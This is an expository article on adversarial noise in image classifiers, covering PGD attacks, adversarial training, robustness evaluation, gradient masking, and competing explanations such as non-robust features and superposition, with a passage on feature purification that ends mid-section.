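# Learning neural network representations that resist and remove unknown adversarial noise

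## Adversarial noise, unknown attacks and the two routes to robustness

An adversarial perturbation, or adversarial noise, is a small change to an input, chosen to make a machine-learning model err while a person would still give the same answer. In the best-known examples, someone changes the pixels of a photograph by amounts too small to see, and a neural network that had labelled the photograph correctly now mislabels it, often with high confidence. The problem is older than deep learning. By 2004, researchers had noticed that spammers could get past simple mail filters by adding innocent words to a message. Many hoped that non-linear models would be harder to fool, but attacks guided by a model's own gradients later defeated those too, including deep networks.

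Testing a system against adversarial noise is useful for security, but also where nobody is attacking. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) argues that a search for the worst case can expose rare failures that random trials would probably miss. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

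### The classifier and the perturbation

A neural classifier has two parts. An encoder turns the input $x$ into a representation $h(x)$, the vector of activations in the last layer before the output weights. A linear output layer then gives each class $c$ a score, or logit,

$$z_c(x) = w_c^\top h(x) + b_c,$$

and the network predicts the class with the highest score. Suppose a perturbation $\delta$ moves the representation by $\Delta h = h(x+\delta) - h(x)$. The lead of the correct class $y$ over a rival $k$ then changes by $(w_y - w_k)^\top \Delta h$, and the prediction flips once that change has eaten up the lead. So a perturbation can move the representation a long way harmlessly, or a short way with fatal effect, depending on the direction.

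Researchers usually measure the size of $\delta$ with a norm. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, the $\ell_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, and the $\ell_1$ norm is the sum of the absolute changes. The attacker's budget $\epsilon$ is the largest norm allowed, and the perturbation set contains every $\delta$ within that limit. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) give the usual formal definition in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*: $x' = x + \delta$ is an adversarial example if $\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon$ and the classifier's answer on $x'$ differs from its answer on $x$. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a common $\ell_\infty$ budget is 8/255, or eight of the 256 brightness levels in a standard image file. The budget has to be small enough to preserve the true label. With a budget above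 0.5, an attacker could turn every image the same uniform grey, and no classifier could tell them apart.

Clean accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly without an attack. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried. Computing the true worst case is usually intractable, as Carlini and colleagues point out, so a measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value, and a better attack can lower it.

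### A linear example

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed that even a linear model is vulnerable if its input has enough dimensions. Take a score $w^\top x$ on a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels with three channels, which makes 3,072 values. (This is the format of CIFAR-10, a ten-class photograph collection that serves as the field's main test bed.) Let every weight have size 0.01 and the budget be 8/255, about 0.0314. The attacker's best move is to push each value up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. All the contributions then have the same sign, and the score shifts by

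$$\epsilon \sum_i |w_i| = 0.0314 \times 0.01 \times 3072 \approx 0.96.$$

If a coin toss decides the sign of each change instead, most contributions cancel, and the typical (root-mean-square) shift is $0.0314 \times 0.01 \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 0.017$. The two perturbations are the same size in every norm mentioned above, but the random one typically produces a shift $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$ times smaller. This ratio grows with the square root of the number of inputs.

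This is why good accuracy under random noise is weak evidence of robustness. It also suggests that training on random noise should help little, which Goodfellow and colleagues tested on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Their ordinary network got 89.4% of adversarial examples wrong. Networks trained with random pixel noise got 86.2% or 90.4% wrong, depending on the kind of noise, while training on adversarial examples reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

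It is less clear how well the linear explanation applies to deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues thought that modern networks behave linearly enough for it to hold. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption and found significantly more non-linearity along the attack direction than along a random one, with the original and perturbed inputs in different linear regions of the network. This counts against the strict form of the explanation. Many small aligned changes probably still add up, since that only requires the gradient to keep roughly the same direction over a short distance.

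### Finding perturbations and training on them

For a deep network nobody can read the best perturbation off the weights, so attackers search for it. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used both to test networks and to train them. Against an $\ell_\infty$ budget it works like this:

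1. Start from a random point in the perturbation set around $x$.
2. Hold the network's weights fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The loss is a number that rises as the network's answer gets worse.
3. Move every pixel value by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Clip any value that has left the perturbation set back to its edge. This is the projection.
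5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of rounds.

Each round computes $x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$, where $\theta$ is the weights and $\Pi$ is the projection. A single step of size $\epsilon$ from $x$ itself gives the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues had used.

Adversarial training puts this search inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as a min-max problem over the perturbation set $\mathcal{S}$:

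$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the examples the attack finds. In practice, PGD perturbs each batch of images against the current weights, and the optimiser then updates the weights on the perturbed batch. If the inner maximum were exact and the resulting loss close to zero, no change in $\mathcal{S}$ could fool the network. PGD only approximates the maximum, and the loss on real image data stays well above zero. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, their network reached 87.3% accuracy on clean images, 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. The same architecture reached 95.2% on clean images with ordinary training, so adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 7.9 percentage points.

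Those three figures for one network show how much the result depends on the tester's effort. PGD can also fail outright. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traced many of these failures to the fixed step size and the usual loss, cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. If the network's scores are very large, that probability rounds to 1, the gradient rounds to zero and the search stalls, even though the network is no more robust.

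Their remedy, AutoAttack, combines four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that halve the step size when progress stalls, one using cross-entropy and the other a loss that stays the same when all the scores are multiplied by the same factor. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and instead tries random changes and keeps the ones that help. An image counts as safe only if all four attacks fail on it. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for all but one of 49 published models, and the gap exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them. One CIFAR-10 model had 79.67% accuracy under the cross-entropy attack but 40.22% under the full set. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences.

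### What the defender may not know

An agnostic defence is designed without knowing the attack algorithm, the norm or the budget that it will face. A defence that handles one of these unknowns may still fail against another.

Of the details of an attack, the algorithm is the easiest for a defender to do without knowing. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the losses it reached were tightly clustered. They conjectured that a network that resists PGD will resist any attack that relies on gradients alone. The conjecture has held up reasonably well for adversarial training. AutoAttack, published three years later, lowered the robust accuracy of one of their CIFAR-10 networks from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%.

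Not knowing the norm or the budget is worse. The min-max problem covers only perturbations in the set $\mathcal{S}$, so solving it guarantees nothing outside that set. An attacker with an $\ell_2$ budget may change a few pixels by more than an $\ell_\infty$ limit allows, and a network trained only within that limit has had no training on such changes. To measure the effect, researchers train against one norm and test on others. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), a study of pretrained image networks, trained with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255 and also tested against attacks with an $\ell_2$ budget of 2 and an $\ell_1$ budget of 75.

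The change may also have no norm bound. Blur, snow or heavy compression can alter an image greatly under any of these norms while a person still recognises the object. An $\epsilon$ large enough to allow them would also allow changes that turn one object into another. Outside vision, the size of the change may not matter. A disguised malicious program, for example, can contain any amount of new code as long as it keeps its malicious behaviour.

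Carlini and colleagues warn that a defence without a stated threat model (a description of the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities) is often either impossible or trivial to refute. This matters for agnostic defences because their designers may leave the perturbation set open, but anyone testing them must specify one. A good score on five kinds of perturbation does not show robustness to others. Carlini and colleagues also regard norm-bounded tests as a poor match for real threats, but worth running because a network that fails them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions.

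### Two routes, and two meanings of purification

One way to make a classifier robust is to change the encoder so that $h(x+\delta)$ stays close to $h(x)$, at least in the directions that the output weights use. Designers can do this by changing the training data, the loss or the network's structure, or by adding noise to its hidden layers. They make these changes before the network is attacked.

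The other route is to remove the noise at test time. A cleaning step $g$ goes in front of the classifier $f$, and the system predicts $f(g(x))$. The cleaning step should change a clean input little and map a perturbed input to something near the original. It can also work on a hidden activation instead of the input. This suits an agnostic defender because $g$ requires a model of clean data but, in principle, no model of the attack. Diffusion models are a natural candidate because they learn to remove Gaussian noise from data step by step. However, $g$ becomes part of the system, so an attacker can target $g$ and $f$ together.

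The literature uses "purification" for both routes. In weight purification, adversarial training removes small parts of the learned weights that attacks exploit. Test-time purification leaves the weights unchanged and cleans an input or an activation just before the prediction. The two methods have little else in common, so evidence that one works does not show that the other does.

### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

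Many defences have looked robust only because of gradient masking, which makes gradients useless to the attacker but leaves the network's errors in place. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference, all of which were said to withstand an attacker with full access to the network. Seven relied on masking, and the paper's attacks broke six of those completely and the seventh in part. Adversarial training was one of the two that did not, and it kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack.

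Gradient masking has several sources: an operation without a usable derivative, randomness at prediction time, or a computation so long that the gradient vanishes or explodes. Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs: one-step attacks beat iterative ones, gradient-free attacks beat gradient-based ones, unlimited perturbations fail to reduce accuracy to zero, random sampling finds errors that gradient search misses, and a larger perturbation budget does not make attacks more successful. A clear example is the k-winners-take-all network, which keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change in the input changes which ones are kept. Its designers reported 52.4% robust accuracy. In Croce and Hein's tests, the gradient-free Square Attack alone cut this to 20.44%, well below the accuracy left by any gradient-based attack, and the full set of attacks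 cut it to 18.50%.

The solution is an adaptive attack, which the tester designs with full knowledge of the defence. Carlini and colleagues base this on Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except a replaceable key is public. The attacker therefore knows the defence even when the defender is agnostic and may know nothing about the attacker. Two ideas that recur in these tests are very important for purifiers.

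The first deals with steps that have no useful derivative. The tester runs the real defence forwards but replaces the awkward step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. For a purifier, this approximation is often trivial because the output resembles the input by design, so the tester can treat the purifier as a function that changes nothing. The resulting gradients are slightly wrong, but they can still guide the search to success over many rounds.

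If a randomised defence draws fresh random numbers for every prediction, the gradient from a single draw may point in almost any direction. An attacker can instead average the gradients over many draws, which estimates the gradient of the defence's average output. This stays within the rules because the attacker uses only the distribution of the random numbers, not the particular draw. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each step against three randomised models. For two of them, robust accuracy was more than twenty points below the published figure.

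Passing the five checks does not prove that a defence is free of gradient masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that researchers had come to treat the list as a sufficient test, although it does not capture every case of masking. An adaptive evaluation by the defence's own designers may not be enough either. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) used existing techniques to substantially lower the accuracy of thirteen published defences, nearly all of which had come with adaptive tests. A common fault in those tests was reusing an attack built for a different defence.

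Tramèr and colleagues' conclusion that adaptive attacks cannot be automated now looks a little too strong. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) describes a program that builds an attack for each defence from known components, though its developers claim to automate only part of the work. On 10 of 24 defences, it found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, the standard test, which had therefore overstated the robustness of those ten. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that covered more than 120 models by the time of *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), accordingly gives two figures for each defence: its accuracy under AutoAttack and the best known estimate from any attack.

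## Why ordinary representations are fragile

Ordinary training optimizes only the average loss on unperturbed inputs, so a network can come to rely on patterns that predict the label well but that a small perturbation can reverse. It can also represent so many features in one layer that they interfere with one another. Experiments support both explanations, which conflict less than the papers' titles suggest.

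### Useful patterns that are easy to reverse

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that many attacks work by changing patterns that really do predict the label. For a problem with two classes, $y = \pm 1$, they define a feature as any function $f$ from inputs to real numbers, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label, so that $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)] \ge \rho$ for some $\rho > 0$. It is robustly useful if some correlation survives the worst perturbation in the set $\Delta$:

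$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta} y f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0.$$

A non-robust feature is useful but fails this second test even at $\gamma = 0$. The definition depends on $\Delta$, so the same feature can be robust to one attacker and non-robust to another.

Ilyas and colleagues analysed the case of two Gaussian classes. As an example with invented numbers, suppose an input has two independent coordinates. The first averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages only ±0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Used alone, the second coordinate gives the right class 97.7% of the time, compared with 84.1% for the first. The most accurate classifier weights each coordinate by its mean divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 40, and is right 98.7% of the time.

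An attacker who can shift the input by 0.2 can change the second coordinate's average from 0.1 to −0.1, which reduces accuracy to 9%. A classifier that used only the first coordinate would still be right 78.8% of the time after a shift of the same size. The classifier that is most accurate without an attack is therefore the fragile one, and more training data would not change that. Ilyas and colleagues proved that adversarial training in this setting still learns the true class means but overestimates the variances. The relative error is greatest in the directions with the least variance, so the classifier gives the second coordinate much less weight.

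### Datasets with only one kind of feature

Nobody can list the features in a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used trained networks as filters. They first trained a ResNet-50, a common image network with 50 layers, against $\ell_2$ perturbations of up to 0.5. Then, for each CIFAR-10 training image $x$, they picked another training image at random and adjusted its pixels by 1,000 steps of gradient descent to bring its representation close to that of $x$:

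$$\min_{x_r} \|g(x_r) - g(x)\|_2,$$

where $g$ maps an image to the robust network's representation. They gave the new image $x_r$ the label of $x$. The starting image had nothing to do with that label, so any feature that the robust network ignores should carry no information about it on average. The same procedure with an ordinary network as the filter produced a non-robust dataset. Finally, they trained fresh networks on each dataset in the ordinary way and tested them on the untouched test images.

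| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, $\ell_2$ budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, $\ell_2$ budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, robust dataset | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, non-robust dataset | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training on the robust dataset gave a network some robustness without training it on attacks, so the images must partly determine how robust a network is. But the new network had less than a third of its source network's robust accuracy at the larger budget, so the filtered images transferred only part of the robustness gained through adversarial training.

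Another experiment isolated the effect of the perturbations. For each image, Ilyas and colleagues chose a target class $t$, used PGD to find a perturbation of at most 0.5 in $\ell_2$ norm that made an ordinary network classify the image as $t$, and stored the perturbed image under the label $t$. To a person, the whole dataset looks mislabelled. Yet networks trained on it reached 63.3% accuracy on the untouched CIFAR-10 test images when $t$ was random, and 43.7% when $t$ was always the next class in the list. Guessing would give 10%. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, the figures were 87.9% and 64.4%.

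The dataset that shifts every label to the next class is the harder test, because the visible content perfectly predicts the wrong label. A network that had learned from visible content would therefore misclassify nearly every test image. The network instead scored 43.7%, so it learned a great deal from the perturbations even though the visible content was an easier cue. The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that also help to classify unmodified photographs. This is evidence against the idea that attacks only exploit accidents of one network's weights, though it does not show that every attack works through useful features.

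### Bugs, leaks and shortcuts

*A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran were both sceptical of these results at first, and that each independently reproduced the relabelling experiment. The dispute since then has been about what the results mean.

*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) examines another mechanism. When the target labels are random, a perturbation can shift a robust feature slightly towards the new label, and a network can learn from that correlation. This leak accounts for a little of the accuracy in the random version, but Goh found no sign of it in the fixed-shift version, where the robust features start out strongly associated with the wrong label. Eric Wallace's *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* shows that perturbations are not necessary. A network can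 learn something about the true test set from another network's ordinary mistakes, or from that network's labels for unrelated pictures. This makes the relabelling result less specific to adversarial noise but does not explain it away, because the wrong labels still pass on the features that the first network uses.

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) built perturbations that fool one network but do not transfer to others, and from which a new network learns nothing. He also constructed a dataset that has no non-robust features but on which networks can still become vulnerable, through overfitting or wrong labels. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) agreed that such bugs exist and said they had never claimed otherwise, but argued that fixing the bugs would leave the useful, brittle features in place. *Adversarial Samples Are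 Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes bugs from features, and uses the term "adversarial bugs" only for attacks that exploit blind spots of one particular set of weights without directly using features of the data.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) questioned whether non-robust features should be called useful. They trained encoders on the robust and non-robust datasets in four ways, with labels, by matching altered views of the same image, by filling in hidden patches, and by removing Gaussian noise. For each encoder, they fitted a linear classifier to the representation and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached on natural images. The lowest of the four ratios on CIFAR-10 was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, the ratios were 0.672 and 0.134.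 Attacks transferred well between architectures trained with labels but poorly between training methods, even with the same architecture.

Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to a training method. This narrows the original claim, but the relabelling result still holds, because the networks attacked in that experiment were trained on labels, and the shortcuts do predict the label for those networks.

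The robust dataset did worse in the same study. One classifier trained on robust images kept 14.35% accuracy under PGD and 12.37% under AutoAttack with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255. Among the encoders trained in the four ways, the lowest robust accuracy was 0.23% or 1.16%, depending on which network supplied the robust images. Part of the drop from the 48.20% in the table probably comes from the change of norm and budget, which would still be a problem for a defender who doesn't know the attack in advance.

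### Features that share dimensions

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggested that the non-robust features of an ordinary network respond to small patterns that are usually entangled with larger, robust patterns that a person would recognise. Superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, gives a geometric reason why features might become entangled inside a network.

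The argument starts from the assumption that a layer's activations are a sum of feature directions, $h = \sum_i a_i v_i$, where $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ in the input and $v_i$ is a direction of length one. A layer with $d$ dimensions has room for at most $d$ perpendicular directions, so if it stores more features than that, some of them must overlap. To read feature $j$, a later layer projects $h$ onto $v_j$ and obtains

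$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i \, (v_j^\top v_i).$$

The sum on the right is the interference. Natural inputs contain few features at a time, so most of the $a_i$ are zero and the interference stays small. An attacker can slightly change many features at once, in a combination that natural inputs never produce, so that all the terms add in the same direction. Such crowding is common. A ResNet-18, for instance, sorts images into 1,000 ImageNet classes using a 512-dimensional representation.

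Stevinson and colleagues worked out the best attack on a linear network that compresses an input to $h = W_e x$ and then computes class scores $z = W_d h$. Let $w_c$ be the row of $W_d$ for class $c$. According to their Proposition 1, the perturbation of a given $\ell_2$ size that most increases the lead of class $k$ over class $j$ satisfies

$$\delta \propto W_e^\top (w_k - w_j).$$

A perturbation $\delta$ changes the lead by $(w_k - w_j)^\top W_e \delta$, so for a fixed length of $\delta$, the change is largest when $\delta$ points in the same direction as $W_e^\top (w_k - w_j)$. In the paper's trained networks, the encoder and decoder directions for each class roughly coincided. The best attack therefore changes the evidence for class $i$ in proportion to $w_i^\top (w_k - w_j)$. This quantity is zero for every class except $j$ and $k$ if the class directions are perpendicular, but when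 they overlap, evidence about unrelated classes also moves the decision.

A case with four classes and two dimensions can be done by hand. Give the classes the directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(-1,0)$ and $(0,-1)$, and let the right answer be the class with the most evidence. With evidence $(0.5, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2)$, opposite directions partly cancel and the representation is

$$h = (0.5 - 0.2,\; 0.2 - 0.2) = (0.3,\; 0).$$

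The four scores are 0.3, 0, −0.3 and 0, so the network correctly predicts class 1. Proposition 1 gives the pattern $(-1, 1, 1, -1)$ for changing the prediction to class 2. Adding 0.08 times this pattern changes the evidence to $(0.42, 0.28, 0.28, 0.12)$. Class 1 still has the most evidence, but the representation is now $(0.14, 0.16)$, so the network predicts class 2.

With four perpendicular directions, each score would equal the evidence for its class. The same pattern would then change the answer only beyond a size of 0.15, where $0.5 - 0.15 = 0.2 + 0.15$, and at that point the true class changes too. The two-dimensional network fails beyond 0.075 because changes to the evidence for classes 3 and 4 also affect its choice between 1 and 2, to which they should be irrelevant. The overlap halves the perturbation size an $\ell_\infty$ attacker needs. An $\ell_2$ attacker, who would leave classes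 3 and 4 alone in the perpendicular network, gains less, with the size needed falling from about 0.21 to 0.15.

### Tests of the superposition account

Stevinson and colleagues trained linear networks on a larger version of this task and compared the perturbations that PGD found with the predicted ones. The average cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones) was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 with 30 classes in 10, and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30. Random directions had a similarity of about zero. The close match is not very surprising, because in a linear network the gradient that PGD follows is built from the vectors in Proposition 1. The result confirms that attacks use the overlap when there is one, but it provides little evidence about how much harm the overlap does.

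Experiments that varied the amount of overlap give stronger evidence. When the networks had as many dimensions as classes, they learned perpendicular class directions, and 1,000 attempts at each tested budget produced no adversarial example, because any change that altered the network's answer also changed the true class. Robust accuracy fell steadily as the researchers added classes without adding dimensions. When they forced one class direction to stay perpendicular to all the others, attacks between the remaining classes did not change the inputs for that class.

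The geometry also affects how well attacks transfer between models. Rotating all the feature directions leaves their inner products unchanged, so two networks whose directions differ only by a rotation have the same best attacks (Proposition 2). To vary the geometry, Stevinson and colleagues changed which inputs tended to be active together in the training data. With independent inputs, networks trained from different random starts arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks on one worked on another. Pairing the inputs raised transfer to 33%. Correlations that linked all the classes in a ring produced nearly the same arrangement every time, and transfer reached 98%.

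For photographs, they trained vision transformers (networks that process an image as a sequence of patches) with a narrow layer just before the output. They used the gradients at the input to estimate how much each attack raised or lowered every class's score, then compared this with the pattern predicted from the output weights alone. They left out the source and target classes, which would have inflated the agreement. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 with a two-dimensional layer and fell to 0.16 with ten dimensions, one for each class. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100.

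Strong weight decay (a penalty on large weights) had a similar effect even without a narrow layer, reducing the number of dimensions the representation effectively used from 29 to 6 and raising the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. These tests show that the overlap shapes the attacks, but they do not measure how much of the network's vulnerability it causes. The correlation of 0.16 at ten dimensions suggests that overlap between class directions explains little about attacks on networks whose representations use more dimensions.

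Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tried to show that superposition and adversarial vulnerability each affect the other. They began with small networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and reconstruct them. Such a network stores more features when each is rarely active, so they trained 30 networks on data of varying sparsity and attacked each with perturbations equal to 10% of the average input size. Vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, except for a dip where the features had formed pairs pointing in opposite directions.

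Gorton and Lewis next trained the same networks on an equal mixture of clean and adversarial inputs. At a given sparsity, these networks stored fewer features per dimension than the ordinary ones. In one pair they examined closely, the ordinary network had about twice the average interference of the robust one. The adversarially trained networks were also more robust than their level of superposition predicted. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that some arrangements of overlapping features are safer than others, which would also explain the dip.

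The last experiment used ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet, either ordinarily or adversarially with $\ell_2$ budgets of 1, 3 and 5. Nobody can count the features in such a network directly, so Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a layer's activations from a small number of learned directions. The reconstruction error was smaller for more robust networks. They interpreted this as a sign of less superposition and could think of no other explanation. But adversarial training may also make a network discard brittle features, as in the Gaussian example. A layer with fewer features would be easier to reconstruct, and the network might be more robust because it discarded those features rather than because interference fell. Testing this would require changing the superposition in a real network directly, which Gorton and Lewis had no way of doing.

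### How noise grows between layers

A perturbation that is invisible in the image must become large enough to change the answer somewhere on the way to the output. For a small perturbation, the change in one layer's activations is approximately a matrix times the change in the layer before, $\Delta h_l \approx J_l \, \Delta h_{l-1}$. Such a matrix stretches some directions more than others. If its stretch factors (singular values) along $n$ perpendicular input directions are $\sigma_1 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_n$, noise in a random direction grows by a typical factor of

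$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}\textstyle\sum_i \sigma_i^2},$$

while noise in the worst direction grows by $\sigma_1$. Suppose a layer has 1,000 dimensions, with ten stretch factors of 10 and 990 of 0.5. Random noise then grows by about 1.12 and the worst perturbation by 10. Multiplying the largest factors over all layers gives an upper limit on the growth, a Lipschitz bound, which some network designs keep low. Real growth is usually smaller because the direction that one layer stretches most need not be one that the next layer also stretches. PGD takes account of this automatically, since its gradient runs through all the layers at once.

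Evidence from trained networks is patchier. According to *On the Limitations of Denoising Strategies as Adversarial Defenses* (Niu, Yang and colleagues, 2020), Liao and colleagues observed that perturbations look small in the image but grow in the higher layers, so they trained a denoiser guided by hidden features. In their reply to the comments on non-robust features, Engstrom and colleagues measured the largest change that a small perturbation can cause in a layer and divided it by the average distance between the layer's representations of two different images. By this measure, the first few layers of VGG16 and AlexNet, two older image networks, were almost as robust as those of an adversarially trained ResNet-50, but their later layers were not. The adversarially trained network was robust in every layer.

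Gorton and Lewis counted how many autoencoder features were active at five depths of a ResNet-18, averaged over 100,000 images for each condition.

| Layer | Clean images | One-step attack | PGD | PGD relative to clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 | 1.1 |
| Stage 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 | 1.3 |
| Stage 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 | 1.2 |
| Stage 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 | 1.4 |
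| Stage 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 | 2.8 |

The one-step attack disturbs the first layer more than PGD does, but by the last stage it barely changes the number of active features, while PGD almost triples it. We would expect this if a strong attack perturbs the input in directions that later layers amplify. However, the number of active features doesn't measure the size of the noise, and an autoencoder may also respond erratically to activations unlike those it was trained on.

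Neither group passed random noise of the same size through the same layers, so these measurements do not show how much of the growth is specific to attacks. The available evidence on random noise covers only the network's outputs. Niu and colleagues added Gaussian noise to clean ImageNet photographs and saw no obvious effect on the accuracy of a ResNet-152. A one-step attack with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, however, cut accuracy from 79% to 11%. Deleting a random 80% of that perturbation raised accuracy only to 17%.

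They also compared the classifier's feature maps with those of an autoencoder, which reconstructs images. The attack filled the classifier's maps with visible noise but left little visible noise in the autoencoder's. The comparison is not quite fair because the attack was aimed at the classifier, but it suggests that how much the noise grows depends on what a network has learned to extract and not only on its depth.

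### Where the explanations conflict

Non-robust features and superposition can each make a network fragile without the other. The Gaussian example has two features in two dimensions, so they don't overlap, but the best classifier still fails. In the evidence task, every input is genuine evidence for its class. Networks with enough dimensions had no adversarial examples, so the narrower networks were fragile because of their representations. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, but not that it is necessary.

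The explanations disagree about what causes brittleness. Ilyas and colleagues attribute it to the data and the perturbation set, so a wider layer would not help. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust if a network stores it at right angles to the directions that matter for the decision, and brittle if it overlaps with them. Neither view covers every case. CIFAR-10 has ten classes and a ResNet-50 representation has 2,048 dimensions, which leaves ample room for perpendicular class directions, yet the ordinary network in the first table had no robust accuracy left at a budget of 0.5. If superposition causes that failure, the overlap must be among features in earlier layers or in the few dimensions the network actually uses.

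The relabelling experiment also seems hard to reconcile with superposition. If a brittle feature were just a robust one contaminated by useless interference, the fixed-shift dataset would teach a network to attach the robust part to the wrong class, and the network would fail on the test set. Engstrom and colleagues made this argument against a construction of Goh's, and it seems to apply to superposition too. Gorton and Lewis reply in effect that interference attacks use features that are useful in their own right. The four-class example supports them to some extent, since the perturbation towards class 2 includes 0.08 of real evidence for class 2. Their experiments don't show whether such traces are strong enough to produce 43.7% accuracy on real photographs.

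The two accounts are fairly compatible in explaining why attacks transfer between networks. Networks trained on similar data can learn the same brittle features, and correlations in that data can also lead them to arrange features in the same way. Li and colleagues' finding that attacks transfer poorly between training methods fits either account, provided that the training objective helps determine which features a network learns and how it arranges them. The finding is harder to reconcile with the idea that the data alone determine the attack.

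Growth across layers explains how a small change becomes a large one but not which changes grow, so it is compatible with both explanations. A layer may amplify a direction because it carries a faint but useful signal, or because many features overlap there. Gorton and Lewis expect interference to compound, because spurious activations in one layer act as adversarial input to the next. Ordinary training may also leave small, dense mixtures of unrelated patterns in the weights, which would make a layer sensitive to noise even where its main features are robust.

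## How adversarial training cleans the learned weights

In *Feature Purification*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) proved for a simplified kind of data that clean training (ordinary training on unperturbed data) leaves dense mixtures in a network's weights and that adversarial training removes them. They argue that clean training already finds most of each robust feature, and that adversarial training only removes a small part that makes it fragile, rather than replacing brittle features with robust ones.

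### Data built from a few patterns at a time

The theory uses sparse coding, an old model of images, text and speech in which each input combines a few patterns from a large dictionary:

$$x = Mz + \xi.$$

The columns $M_1, \dots, M_d$ of the matrix $M$ are the dictionary patterns, which are perpendicular unit vectors. The entries of $z$ are the strengths of these patterns. Only about $k$ entries are nonzero, with $k$ below $\sqrt{d}$, and their sizes lie between $1/\sqrt{k}$ and 1. The noise $\xi$ can have a larger norm than the signal. The label is the sign of $\sum_j w_j^\star z_j$, where the fixed weights $w_j^\star$ are similar in size, so every pattern matters about equally. Because the patterns are perpendicular, overlap between them (superposition) cannot cause any fragility in this setting.

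Without noise, a linear classifier that adds up all $d$ patterns labels every input correctly. But an attacker can change its answer with a perturbation of length about $1/\sqrt{d}$ by shifting all $d$ patterns slightly at once. A better classifier ignores any pattern weaker than a threshold of about $1/(2\sqrt{k})$. Under a small attack, the absent patterns stay below this threshold, so the attacker can only use the $k$ patterns that are present, and changing the answer requires a perturbation of length about $1/\sqrt{k}$.

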